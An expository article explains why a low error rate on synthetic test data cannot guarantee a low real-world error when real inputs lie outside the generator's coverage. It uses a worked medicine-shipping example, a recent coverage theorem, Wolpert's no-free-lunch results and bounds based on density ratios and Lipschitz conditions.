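# Why low error on synthetic data cannot certify low real-world error when real data lies outside the synthetic support

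## What a score on synthetic test data measures

Developers usually estimate how often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, makes mistakes by running it on labelled cases from real use. They can also test it on synthetic data, which come from a generator such as a simulator, a statistical model of older records, or a language model with a prompt. For example, a company that is about to start shipping chilled medicines has a classifier that uses the temperature recorded in transit to mark each shipment fit or spoiled. No shipment has gone out yet, so the team simulates a million shipments with known labels. The classifier misjudges 1,000 of them, an error rate of 0.1%. How close this figure is to the error rate in use depends on how the simulated shipments relate to the real ones, which the team cannot learn from the simulated data alone.

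### Why developers test on generated cases

The events that matter most are often too rare to collect data on. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that produces camera and laser-scanner data for scenes its cars are very unlikely to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. By February 2026, its cars had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

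One reason to use synthetic data in medicine is to reduce cost and delay. Makers of imaging devices must run trials that can take years and cost millions of dollars before the US Food and Drug Administration approves a product. The agency is exploring synthetic patient data that could cut this to months, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The statistician Yulia Gel and colleagues have built a tool that checks synthetic mammograms against real ones before they are used. Privacy is another reason. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) gives the example of banks that share synthetic records because rules restrict sharing real ones.

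*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) considers testers who have only a handful of labelled real samples. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on a real test set to produce extra cases for small subgroups, such as young women or Black men. Their estimates of a classifier's performance in these groups were off by 11.9 on average, against 20.3 when they used the real test set alone. This result is the best argument for synthetic tests. A generator that has learned how features relate across the whole data set can represent a small subgroup with less noise than the few real cases in it. But van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail where only a handful of samples exist, and that a test of a future population depends on the tester's assumptions about how that population will differ.

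Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build such simulators and to validate them. The self-driving firm Waabi reports a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on a paired comparison of how its system drives in simulation and on the road. This comparison needs a real drive for every simulated one, so it cannot measure realism in situations that nobody has driven. The evidence of realism is weaker in other fields. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026), a review of test data that developers generate without access to real records, found 37 relevant studies.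 In 13 of them, the reviewers could not tell whether the data resembled real life, and for the other 24 they relied on the studies' own descriptions.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on it

A developer who trains a classifier on generated cases and then tests it on real ones is unlikely to be misled, because the real test exposes a bad generator. Testing on generated cases removes that check, whether the classifier was trained on generated or real data. *SecretFan* (2026), a study of privacy-preserving data generation, tried all four combinations of generated and original data for training and testing. On the first of its three measures, a model trained on generated data scored 0.94 on generated test data and 0.75 on the originals, so the generated test overstated its performance on original data. The generated test understated the performance of a model trained on the originals,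 which scored 0.69 on generated data and 0.88 on original test data.

van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, explain where the flattery comes from. They trained classifiers on one part of a synthetic data set and tested them on the rest. Over five data sets the mean score was 0.841, while the same classifiers reached 0.738 on real data. The classifiers had picked up the generator's mistakes, and the test cases contained the same mistakes, so errors about the world counted as correct answers. On one of the five sets, records of Covid-19 patients, the synthetic test erred the other way and gave 0.832 where the real score was 0.912. A tester therefore cannot simply knock a few points off a synthetic score and call the result cautious.

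### Two distributions and one labelling rule

Suppose the logger in the medicine example shows only four temperatures. The simulator's author thought of broken refrigerators and hot warehouses but not of freezing, which also ruins the product. All figures are invented.

| Temperature | Share of real shipments (P) | Share of simulated shipments (Q) | Density ratio | Chance of being spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
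| −5 °C | 5% | 0% | not finite | 80% |
| 5 °C | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 15 °C | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 0% |
| 25 °C | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 99% |

The real distribution, P, gives the probability of each input-label pair in actual use. The synthetic distribution, Q, gives the probability that the generator produces that pair. The last column shows the labelling rule, which is the probability of each label given the input. Here P and Q share this rule, so a shipment at 25 °C has the same chance of being spoiled whether it is real or simulated, and only the frequency of such shipments differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026), the source of these definitions, makes the same assumption, which favours the generator by taking its labelling rule to be correct.

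The team's classifier marks a shipment as spoiled at 25 °C and as fit otherwise. Its synthetic error is the share of cases it gets wrong under Q. These are all hot shipments that are still good, which make up 10% × 1% = 0.1% of cases, matching the team's test result. Its real error is the share it gets wrong under P, which is 15% × 1% from hot shipments plus 5% × 80% from frozen ones, or 4.15%.

Some of that error is unavoidable. The best possible classifier (the Bayes classifier) picks the more likely label for every input, so it marks both 25 °C and −5 °C as spoiled. It still errs on 1.15% of real shipments, because temperature does not fully determine the label. This error rate is the Bayes error, and any error above it is called excess error. The team's classifier has an excess error of 3 percentage points on real shipments but zero on the simulator, where no classifier could have a lower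 error rate.

A team can only end up with a classifier from its model class, the set of classifiers that its chosen architecture can represent. A program that can only apply a cut-off ("spoiled at or above this temperature") can represent five different classifiers on these four inputs, and the best possible one is not among them. A program that can store a separate label for each temperature can represent all sixteen possible classifiers. For richer inputs, such as images, a model class is called expressive if it can approximate very irregular classifiers. Large neural networks are the usual example.

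Three quantities describe how far apart P and Q are. The density ratio is how many times more likely an input is in reality than under the generator. It is 1.5 at 25 °C and not finite at −5 °C, where the generator's probability is zero. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. In the example, that set is the frozen and hot shipments, which have probability 20% under P and 10% under Q, so the distance is 10 percentage points. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Turning Q into P requires moving 5% of the probability from 15 °C to −5 °C and another 5% from 15 °C to 25 °C, so the distance is 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 degrees.

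The Wasserstein distance between real and simulated data can be tiny while the total variation distance is at its maximum. If the simulator reproduces all four real temperatures in the right proportions, but a calibration error adds 0.001 degrees to every reading, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 degrees. The total variation distance is 100%, because no simulated reading equals a real one. When a generated image looks right, a person is noticing closeness in the Wasserstein sense, which does not imply that the generator ever produces the real inputs.

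### What a larger test adds

Enlarging the test makes the estimate of the synthetic error more precise. If the simulated shipments are independent draws from Q, the standard error of the measured rate is √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the synthetic error and n is the number of cases. With a million cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.094% to 0.106%. With a hundred million, it runs from 0.0994% to 0.1006%. Neither test set contains a frozen shipment, and the real error is still 4.15%, about forty times the upper end of the wider interval.

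*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for tests of language models, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The confidence interval refers to the mean score over that population. For a generated test, the population is whatever the generator would produce if it ran forever. The interval is correct for that mean only if the draws are independent. A thousand variants of one template carry less information than a thousand separate cases, so the guide recommends reporting the number of clusters of related questions next to the number of questions.

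*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set, and its interval is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions were included. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Error in real use is a third quantity. It equals one minus generalized accuracy only if "similar to those in the set" describes what users will send, which a statistical formula cannot establish.

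### Covered and uncovered inputs

The Lebesgue decomposition, a theorem of measure theory, makes coverage exact. For any P and Q, it divides the possible inputs into a covered set and an uncovered set, and the generator gives the uncovered set probability zero. Any part of the covered set that has probability zero under the generator also has probability zero in reality, so a density ratio exists on the covered set. The uncovered mass is the share of real cases that fall in the uncovered set. In the example, the uncovered set is the single temperature −5 °C, and the uncovered mass is 5%.

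Real error splits along the same line:

real error = error on covered inputs + error on uncovered inputs

For the team's classifier, the equation is 4.15% = 0.15% + 4%, where both terms are shares of all real shipments. The uncovered term is 4% because frozen shipments make up 5% of the total and the classifier gets 80% of them wrong. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, the uncovered term can't exceed the uncovered mass. A team that knew its uncovered mass was at most 5% could therefore get an upper limit on its real error by adding five percentage points to its estimate for the covered inputs. But the uncovered mass depends on P, so the team can't determine it from draws from Q alone.

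The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set of inputs that carries all of its probability. For the simulator, it consists of 5, 15 and 25 °C. Real data outside the synthetic support is the clearest case of uncovered data, and the one people often describe, but real data inside the support can also be uncovered. Suppose each shipment carries two loggers with continuous readings, and both take their signal from a single sensor, so the two readings always agree. Plotted against each other, the real readings lie on the diagonal of a square. If a simulator draws the two readings independently and evenly across their range, its support is the whole square, including the diagonal. But it produces an exactly matching pair with probability zero, because a line has no area, so the whole real distribution is uncovered.

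The reverse case, where a thin synthetic set lies inside a thick real one, may be common among generators. Odunlami and colleagues note that variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two older families of image generator, map a small number of random inputs into a much larger data space, so their output probably fills fewer dimensions than real data do. They call the situation less clear for diffusion models and other newer families, which may give positive density to the entire space.

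Computers round numbers, so nothing on a computer is infinitely thin. This weakens the loggers example. If both readings are in tenths of a degree over a range of 30 degrees, about one simulated pair in 300 matches, so a million cases include about 3,300 matching pairs. But with ten loggers on one sensor, all ten readings agree in only about one in 2 × 10²² simulated shipments. The real inputs then count as covered, with a finite density ratio, but no test that anyone could run would contain one. The same problem can arise with images, which have many more than ten values.

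### Three faults of a synthetic test

A synthetic test can mislead through wrong proportions, wrong labels or missing regions, and each calls for a different repair.

Wrong proportions arise when the generator produces every kind of input but some too often and others too seldom. The simulator makes too few hot shipments, so the synthetic error of 0.1% understates even the covered part of the real error, which is 0.15%. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel et al.) gives the example of a patient-record generator that produces many old patients and hardly any young ones. If the tester knows the density ratio, they can correct the estimate by weighting each mistake by that ratio. Counting each mistake on a hot shipment one and a half times turns 0.1% into 0.15%. Large ratios make the result noisy because a few cases then carry most of the weight.

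Synthetic data can have realistic inputs but wrong labels. Suppose 3% of real shipments at 15 °C are spoiled, but the simulator labels all of them fit. The team's classifier passes them all, which adds 0.9 percentage points to its real error and nothing to its synthetic error. Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving the synthetic data a separate labelling rule from the real data. Reweighting does not help here, but an independent source of labels does, such as people who relabel a sample of generated texts or images by hand.

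In this example, the frozen shipments are the missing region. The test file contains none of them to reweight or relabel, so both repairs can succeed completely and leave the 4% unchanged. Without real labelled cases, the team can only make assumptions about how its classifier and the labelling rule behave at temperatures the simulator never produces. The impossibility result of Odunlami and colleagues concerns only this fault, because it assumes that the generator has a perfect labelling rule and produces an unlimited number of cases.

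## The proof that a classifier can pass every synthetic test and fail on real data

Even with a perfect labelling rule and unlimited generated cases, a developer does not learn how a classifier handles inputs that the generator never produces. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently expressive model class contains a classifier that is almost as good as possible on synthetic data and almost as bad as possible on the real inputs that the generator does not cover. In the 1990s, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute developed a line of argument that leads to a similar conclusion about any single classifier, however simple.

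### What the theorem assumes

The inputs are points in a closed, bounded region of a finite-dimensional space, such as images with a fixed number of pixels. Each input is labelled 0 or 1. Under both P and Q, an input x has label 1 with probability η(x). The model class consists of classifiers whose parameters lie in a closed, bounded set. Each classifier computes a score, converts it to an estimated probability of label 1, and predicts 1 if the estimate is above one half. The scores stay within a fixed range and change continuously with the parameters.

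Odunlami and colleagues use the split between covered inputs, C, and uncovered inputs, U, to build a target. It agrees with the best possible classifier on C but picks the opposite, less likely label at every input in U.

The last assumption concerns expressiveness. For some small number ε, the model class must contain a classifier h that disagrees with the target on at most a share ε of real inputs and at most a share ε of synthetic inputs. Theorem 4 then gives two inequalities:

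synthetic error of h ≤ Bayes error under Q + ε

uncovered error of h ≥ largest uncovered error of any classifier − ε

The uncovered error is the share of all real cases that lie in U and that the classifier gets wrong. Corollary 5 treats the case in which the generator misses reality completely, so that U carries all the real probability:

real error of h ≥ 1 − Bayes error under P − ε

If the input fully determines the label, the Bayes error is zero and the real error of h is within ε of 100%.

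The proof uses only the two labels, the shared labelling rule and the existence of h. The conditions on the region, the scores and the parameters are for other theorems in the same paper. The proof does not depend on how far apart P and Q are, how smoothly the labelling rule varies, or how the classifier is trained.

### The proof

Before any approximation, the target differs from the best possible classifier only on U, where the generator puts no probability. Changing a classifier's answers on a set of probability zero cannot change its error rate, so the target's synthetic error equals the Bayes error under Q.

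Now consider the uncovered inputs. A classifier g that answers 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers 0 is wrong with probability η(x). Its chance of error at x is at most the larger of the two, which is the probability of the likelier label. Averaging over the real inputs in U gives a ceiling that holds for every classifier:

uncovered error of g ≤ ∫ over U of max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) dP(x)

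The target always assigns the less likely label on U, so it is wrong exactly when the likelier label occurs, and its error reaches the ceiling. Where both labels are equally likely, either answer is wrong half the time.

The model class may not contain the target, only the nearby classifier h. Let D be the set of inputs where h and the target disagree. Outside D they make the same errors, so under any distribution their error rates differ by at most the probability of D. That probability is at most ε under both Q and P. Under Q, the synthetic error of h therefore exceeds the Bayes error by at most ε. Under P, the part of D in U also has probability at most ε, so the uncovered error of h is at most ε below the ceiling. These are the two inequalities of Theorem 4.

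In Corollary 5, all the real probability lies in U, so the ceiling is the average probability of the more likely label. The probabilities of the two labels add up to one at every input, and the average probability of the less likely label is the Bayes error, so the ceiling is one minus the Bayes error.

The argument extends to more than two labels if the target assigns the least likely label to each uncovered input. Theorem 4 then holds unchanged, but the formula in Corollary 5 no longer holds because it assumes only two labels.

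### An example with 10% uncovered mass

Suppose that 10% of real medicine shipments freeze and that the simulator still produces no frozen ones. Suppose also that temperature now determines the label exactly, with shipments at −5 °C and 25 °C always spoiled and all others always fit. The best possible classifier marks shipments at both temperatures as spoiled. The adversarial classifier gives the same answers except at −5 °C, where it marks shipments as fit.

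| | Best possible classifier | Adversarial classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic error | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate among covered real shipments | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate among uncovered real shipments | 0% | 100% |
| Real error overall | 0% | 10% |

If the model class can only match the adversarial classifier to within ε = 1%, the synthetic error is at most 1% and the uncovered error is at least 9% of all real shipments, so the classifier misjudges at least 90% of the frozen ones. With ε = 10%, the lower bound on the error for frozen shipments falls to zero. The theorem is therefore useful only when ε is smaller than the uncovered mass, which makes it harder to apply to very small gaps in coverage.

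In the original medicine example, where 5% of shipments freeze and 80% of those are spoiled, the team's classifier is already the kind the theorem describes. It gives the best possible answer at 5, 15 and 25 °C and the less likely answer at −5 °C. Its uncovered error is 4%, the highest possible, while the best possible classifier would have an uncovered error of 1%.

### Which model classes are expressive enough

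Odunlami and colleagues point out that the model class needs to approximate only this one target, not every function, so even a very limited class can satisfy the condition. The temperature cut-off program can represent only five classifiers, but one of them, "spoiled at or above 25 °C", is the target, so the theorem applies with ε = 0.

For images or text, the target may be extremely irregular, and the assumption usually rests on approximation theory. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any Borel measurable function, a category that includes practically every function anyone could write down. Hornik proved a version in 1991, restated by Leshno and colleagues, that fits the theorem directly. For any finite measure on the inputs, networks with a bounded, non-constant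 activation function can approximate a given function as closely as desired, on average over that measure.

Hornik's result, applied to the measure P + Q, gives a network whose absolute difference from the target has an integral of at most ε/2. Rounding the network's output to 0 or 1 gives a wrong answer only where the difference is at least one half. These inputs have a total measure of at most ε, because otherwise the integral would exceed ε/2. The rounded network therefore disagrees with the target on at most ε of the real inputs and at most ε of the synthetic ones, as Theorem 4 requires.

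These approximation theorems hold only if the network has enough hidden units, and they do not establish whether a network of a given size has enough. Odunlami and colleagues therefore also built such classifiers. In one experiment with points in a plane, they trained a network on synthetic points with correct labels and real points with inverted labels. Its error was within 0.17 percentage points of the Bayes error on synthetic data and within 0.16 points of the worst possible error on real data.

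### Why no synthetic test separates the two classifiers

Suppose a tester draws n cases from Q and records the answers of the best possible classifier and of the target. The probability that any of these cases lies in U is zero, however large n is. The two classifiers give identical answers on C, so the tester records the same answers for both. Any number computed from these answers and the correct labels is also the same for both, including the error rate, its confidence interval, the error rate in each subgroup, and the count of each kind of mistake. A developer therefore cannot use synthetic error to choose between the two classifiers.

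A procedure might use synthetic results to certify that a classifier's real error is below 5%. To be trustworthy, it must issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time, whichever classifier it receives. In the example with 10% uncovered mass, the adversarial classifier has a real error of 10%, so the procedure may certify it at most 5% of the time. The perfect classifier produces the same synthetic results, so the procedure can certify it at most 5% of the time too. More synthetic data does not raise this limit.

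Two actual networks would only approximate the ideal pair, so a large enough sample might reveal a difference between them. If each network disagrees with its ideal on at most a fraction ε of synthetic inputs, the two networks disagree on at most 2ε, and the chance that n test cases reveal a difference is at most 2nε. For a million cases and an ε of one in a billion, that chance is at most 0.2%. With an expressive enough model class, ε can be made small enough to keep this chance low for any n, so no fixed sample size can reliably distinguish every such pair.

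A tester could also try an input outside the synthetic samples, such as −5 °C, in both programs. The programs would give different answers, so the tester would know that one of them is wrong about frozen shipments. To know which one, the tester would need the correct label for a frozen shipment, which the simulator doesn't supply but a pharmacist might.

### Whether training finds such a classifier

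Odunlami and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training would produce the adversarial classifier. Training on synthetic data lowers a loss that depends only on covered inputs, so many classifiers that behave very differently on U can have the same loss. Which one the developer gets depends on the architecture, the initial parameter values and the optimisation algorithm. These influences often help the developer. In the paper's image experiments, ordinarily trained networks with a lower synthetic error tended to have a lower real error too. Odunlami and colleagues consider the reason an open question.

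Training can also produce the worst case without anyone intending to build an adversarial classifier. In the medicine example, "spoiled at or above 25 °C" has the lowest synthetic error of the five cut-offs, so a team that minimises synthetic error must choose it. That rule labels everything below 25 °C as unspoiled, which is wrong for frozen medicine.

The theorem also allows the average error to be low, because uncovered inputs can add no more to it than their share of real data. If only 0.1% of shipments freeze, and misclassified covered shipments make up 0.15% of the total, the real error can't exceed 0.25%. That is low enough for many purposes, but a company with a million shipments a year could still release up to a thousand that were spoiled by freezing. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each such mistake does, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

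### One classifier and two labelling rules

Theorem 4 compares two classifiers under one labelling rule. A tester, however, usually has one finished classifier and does not fully know the true labelling rule. A shorter argument covers this case and does not require an expressive model class.

Fix any classifier g and let m be the uncovered mass. Consider two labelling rules that agree on C and are opposite on U. Where one rule gives label 1 the probability η(x), the other gives it 1 − η(x). At each uncovered input, the probability that g is wrong under one rule is the probability that it is right under the other, so the two probabilities of error add up to one. Summed over all real cases in U, this gives:

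uncovered error under one rule + uncovered error under the other = m

At least one of the two uncovered errors is therefore m/2 or more. We can't tell from synthetic data which rule holds, because every generated case lies in C, where the rules agree.

In the medicine example, one rule is that 80% of frozen shipments are spoiled, and the opposite rule is that 20% are, as might be true of a hardier product. The team's classifier passes all frozen shipments, so its uncovered error is 4% under the first rule and 1% under the second, which add up to the uncovered mass of 5%. A simulated dataset of a million shipments, none of them frozen, is equally probable under both rules.

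A tester who knows nothing about the labels on U must allow for an uncovered error of m, not just m/2, because one possible labelling rule contradicts g at every uncovered input. An upper bound that holds for every labelling rule must therefore be at least the error on covered inputs plus m. A tester can justify a smaller bound only by assuming something about the labels. For the team's classifier, the bound is 0.15% + 5% = 5.15%, although its error on real data is 4.15%.

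Both rules in this argument satisfy the covariate-shift assumption, and the generator's labels are perfect under both. A guarantee about g requires a further restriction on how labels behave outside C. Restricting g alone, for example by limiting how abruptly its answers change, isn't enough.

### Wolpert's theorem and the objections to it

The idea behind the two-rule argument predates modern generators. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992), Wolpert proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between how well a classifier fits its training data and its error rate on inputs that do not appear in that data, which he called off-training-set error.

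Wolpert published the best-known version of his argument four years later, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). The paper showed that low error on a large training set does not imply, even with high probability, low error outside it. This holds even if the model class has a small Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class can produce. So, as in the two-rule argument, using a simple classifier does not solve the problem.

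*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the bowl is hot, distinguish eight kinds of bowl, and a learner knows whether each of six kinds tastes good. There are four ways to label the remaining two kinds. Whatever a classifier answers, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings and neither right under the last. Its average error over the four labellings is one half, the same as guessing. Wolpert's result extends this average to all labellings and all learning algorithms.

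Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving every labelling the same weight in the average. They argue that this amounts to assuming that past data never carry any information about new cases, and that under this assumption it is no surprise that all algorithms do equally badly. They hold that Wolpert needs to justify the weighting and hasn't. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the uniform weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms and denies that it expresses a belief about the world. The dispute matters little for synthetic tests, because the two-rule argument takes no average and needs only two labelling rules that the tester can't exclude. But the criticism does show that a tester can make progress by giving reasons to think that some of the conceivable labellings are false.

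In cross-validation, a developer compares several learning algorithms on held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest error. Wolpert's theorem implies that keeping the one with the highest error would do better on unseen inputs just as often, counting over all possible labellings. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct cases where choosing the highest error wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer to do so. Scientists evidently assume something about the world that favours ordinary cross-validation, though Wolpert says nobody has managed to write the assumption down. A developer who ranks models by their synthetic error makes a similar assumption about inputs that the generator never produces.

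Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, raises a different objection. For a fixed test distribution, Wolpert's theorem holds only if the training and test distributions have no inputs in common. Baxter compares this to training a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters, and considers it of little interest to machine learning. This is a persuasive criticism of broad conclusions about learning, but a generator that misses part of reality creates the same situation on the inputs it doesn't cover. A developer may not notice, because generated images can look just like real ones.

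*Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, 2006) shows that when all the data come from one distribution, the error on unseen inputs and the overall error differ by at most the probability that a new case repeats an input from the sample. Few duplicates in the sample indicate that this probability is small. For a data set of 4,177 cases with no repeats, the two errors differ by at most 3.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a set of 20,000 cases with 1,332 repeats, the limit is 65 points, which is too loose to be useful.

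This reply defends ordinary tests on real data against the most pessimistic reading of Wolpert, but it doesn't apply to tests on generated data. Finding few duplicates among simulated shipments would indicate that a new simulated shipment is unlikely to repeat an old one, but not how often real shipments freeze or what label those shipments should have.

### Why a small distance does not help

Uncovered inputs can cause failures even when they lie very close to covered ones. Let the real distribution P be uniform on the 500 even thousandths from 0 to 0.998, and let the synthetic distribution Q be uniform on the 500 odd thousandths from 0.001 to 0.999. Moving each synthetic point 0.001 to the left turns Q into P. The means of the two distributions differ by 0.001, so no other way of turning Q into P moves the probability a shorter average distance, and the Wasserstein distance is exactly 0.001.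 But the two sets share no points, so the uncovered mass and the total variation distance are both 100%.

Let the correct label be 1 for inputs of at least 0.5 and 0 for the rest. The adversarial classifier gives the correct label at every odd thousandth and the wrong label at every even one. Its synthetic error is 0% and its real error is 100%, as in Corollary 5 with ε = 0. On a finer grid, with points a millionth apart, the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.000001, but the errors stay at 0% and 100%. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that even a Wasserstein distance that shrinks to zero cannot guarantee a low real error when the model class is unrestricted.

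A small total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions would help, because the uncovered mass cannot exceed it. In the grid example this distance is at its maximum, and moving the points closer together does not reduce it.

The classifier in the grid example is unusual because it changes its answer 998 times as the input goes from 0 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001, while the best possible classifier changes its answer once. If a developer could rule out such rapid switching in both the classifier and the labelling rule, the small distance between the synthetic and real data would help to bound the real-world error.

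## What full coverage or a limit on abrupt change restores

The adversarial classifier exists because the generator never produces some real inputs and because nothing limits how the classifier and the labels behave on those inputs. Odunlami and colleagues prove that changing either condition restores a guarantee. If the generator produces every real input often enough, low synthetic error implies low real error. If it doesn't, limiting how abruptly the classifier's score and the true label probabilities change can still keep the error low on real inputs close to generated ones.

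### When the generator covers every real input

Theorem 1 treats the ordinary case, in which a developer trains a classifier on n cases from Q and uses it on more cases from Q. Training minimises the log loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. At any chosen level of confidence,

excess error under Q ≲ √(a + rₙ)

where ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". The approximation floor, a, measures how far the best label probabilities that the model class can express lie from the true ones. The sampling term, rₙ, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is larger for richer model classes. If a is zero, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many cases.

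Theorem 3 extends this result to real data under either of two conditions, both of which require an uncovered mass of zero. The first is that the density ratio has a finite upper bound. The real excess error then shrinks at the same rate as the synthetic one, with a larger constant. The second, weaker condition allows the ratio to grow without limit, as long as the average of its s-th power under Q is finite for some s above 1. The bound becomes (a + rₙ)^(1/(2t)), where 1/s + 1/t = 1. For s = 2 and a = 0, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many cases.

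The weaker condition can cover a generator that produces some kinds of input very rarely but leaves none out. Suppose real inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the generator's density at x is 2x. The ratio of real to synthetic density is 1/(2x), which grows without bound as x approaches 0, but the condition still holds for every s below 2. A classifier that errs only on the lowest inputs, which make up 0.1% of generated cases, errs on 3.2% of real ones.

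If the density of real data is at most C times the density of synthetic data at every input, a fixed classifier's excess error on real data is at most C times its excess error on synthetic data, however the classifier was trained. This holds because the excess error at each input is never negative, and weighting it by the density ratio turns the synthetic average into the real one. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls a guarantee of this kind folklore, and *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) presents it as the standard argument for covariate shift.

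Suppose the generator spreads its cases evenly over a region and real inputs lie evenly over one tenth of it. The ratio is 10 in that tenth, so a synthetic excess error of 0.1% means a real excess error of at most 1%. It reaches 1% only if all the mistakes fall in that tenth. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the whole region, the real excess error is also 0.1%, but a tester who doesn't know where the real inputs lie has to allow for 1%.

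Odunlami and colleagues tested full coverage with points in a plane. Real points came from a ring and synthetic points from a disk that contained it. They trained small networks on each kind of data, with 100 random seeds per kind, and tested them all on real points. The median errors fell at comparable rates. With few training points, though, errors varied much more among the networks trained on synthetic data, because a small sample from the disk may by chance have hardly any points in the ring. They therefore recommend generating many more synthetic cases than one would collect real ones, which is sensible when coverage is complete.

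### When the generator covers only part of reality

Most testers can't assume an uncovered mass of zero, but the same argument still works on the part that the generator covers. Let e(x) be the classifier's chance of error at input x, let m be the uncovered mass, and let C now denote the largest density ratio on the covered inputs. Then

error on covered inputs = average under Q of e(x) × density ratio ≤ C × synthetic error

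and the error on uncovered inputs is at most m, so

real error ≤ C × synthetic error + m

For the medicine simulator, C is 1.5, the synthetic error is 0.1% and m is 5%, which gives a limit of 5.15%. More simulated shipments make the estimate of the synthetic error more precise but do not change C or m. Both depend on the real distribution, so the tester must get them from a source other than the simulator. The bound also requires the generator's labels to follow the true labelling rule. Odunlami and colleagues concede that full coverage "can hardly be verified in realistic settings".

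Engineering knowledge can sometimes supply the missing bounds. Suppose the team rebuilds its simulator to draw temperatures evenly from −30 °C to 50 °C, a density of 1.25% per degree. If an engineer knows that all real shipments fall in this range, with a density of at most 20% per degree, then m is zero and C is at most 16. A synthetic error of 0.1% would then certify a real error of at most 1.6%, provided the simulator labels frozen shipments correctly. This approach works for one temperature but not for many measurements. With ten independent readings, each with a ratio of up to 16, C can reach 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. A million simulated cases without a mistake show only that the synthetic error is below about three in a million, and multiplying that by a trillion gives no useful limit.

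### What training does as coverage disappears

The bound allows for every mistake a classifier could make on uncovered inputs, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way may make few of them. Odunlami and colleagues tested how much the position of the gap matters. They started with identical real and synthetic disks, divided into two classes by a straight line, and gradually moved the synthetic disk away.

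When the shift crossed the line, one class disappeared from the training data, and the real error jumped from the Bayes error to chance almost in a single step. Near a shift of 0.225, training runs using the same method and the same kind of data ranged from the Bayes error to chance.

Moving the disk along the line kept the classes balanced. The median real error stayed well below chance even after the disks no longer overlapped, though the runs still varied widely. With the disk in this same position, the network trained on inverted real labels came close to the worst possible error on real data. The same gap in coverage was therefore compatible with classifiers that mostly worked and with one that almost always failed.

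The medicine simulator resembles the first kind of move. It never produces shipments from the other side of the freezing point, where the correct label changes. A team that didn't know freezing changes the label couldn't tell from its simulated data which kind of gap it had.

### A limit on how fast scores and labels change

Theorem 7 gives a guarantee that holds even when the generator covers none of the real data. It assumes that the classifier's score, which is positive where the classifier predicts label 1, has Lipschitz constant L_f, meaning that it changes by at most L_f per unit of distance. It also assumes a Lipschitz constant L* for the true log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of label 1's probability to label 0's, which is positive where label 1 is likelier. Finally, it assumes that both labels have at least some fixed positive probability at every input, which keeps the log-odds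 finite.

Take an input x in the synthetic support where the classifier picks the likelier label, and give it the radius

r(x) = min(|score at x| / L_f, |true log-odds at x| / L*)

All the points closer to x than this radius form a ball. The balls around all such inputs together make up the region within reach, and Theorem 7 states that

real excess error ≤ probability that a real input lies out of reach

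To prove this, take a real input z inside the ball around x. Its distance from x is less than |score at x| / L_f, so the score changes by less than |score at x| between the two points and keeps its sign. The classifier therefore gives z the same label as x. The true log-odds also keep their sign, so the same label is likelier at both points. Since the classifier picks the likelier label at x, it also does so at z. It can therefore disagree with the best possible classifier, and so have excess error, only on real inputs outside every such ball.

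Suppose the score at a generated input is 0.8, the true log-odds are 1.2 and both constants are 4. Dividing the score and the log-odds by 4 gives 0.2 and 0.3, and the radius is the smaller of these, 0.2. The classifier estimates a 69% chance of label 1 at this input, while the true chance is 77%. Despite this error, it picks the more likely label everywhere within a distance of 0.2.

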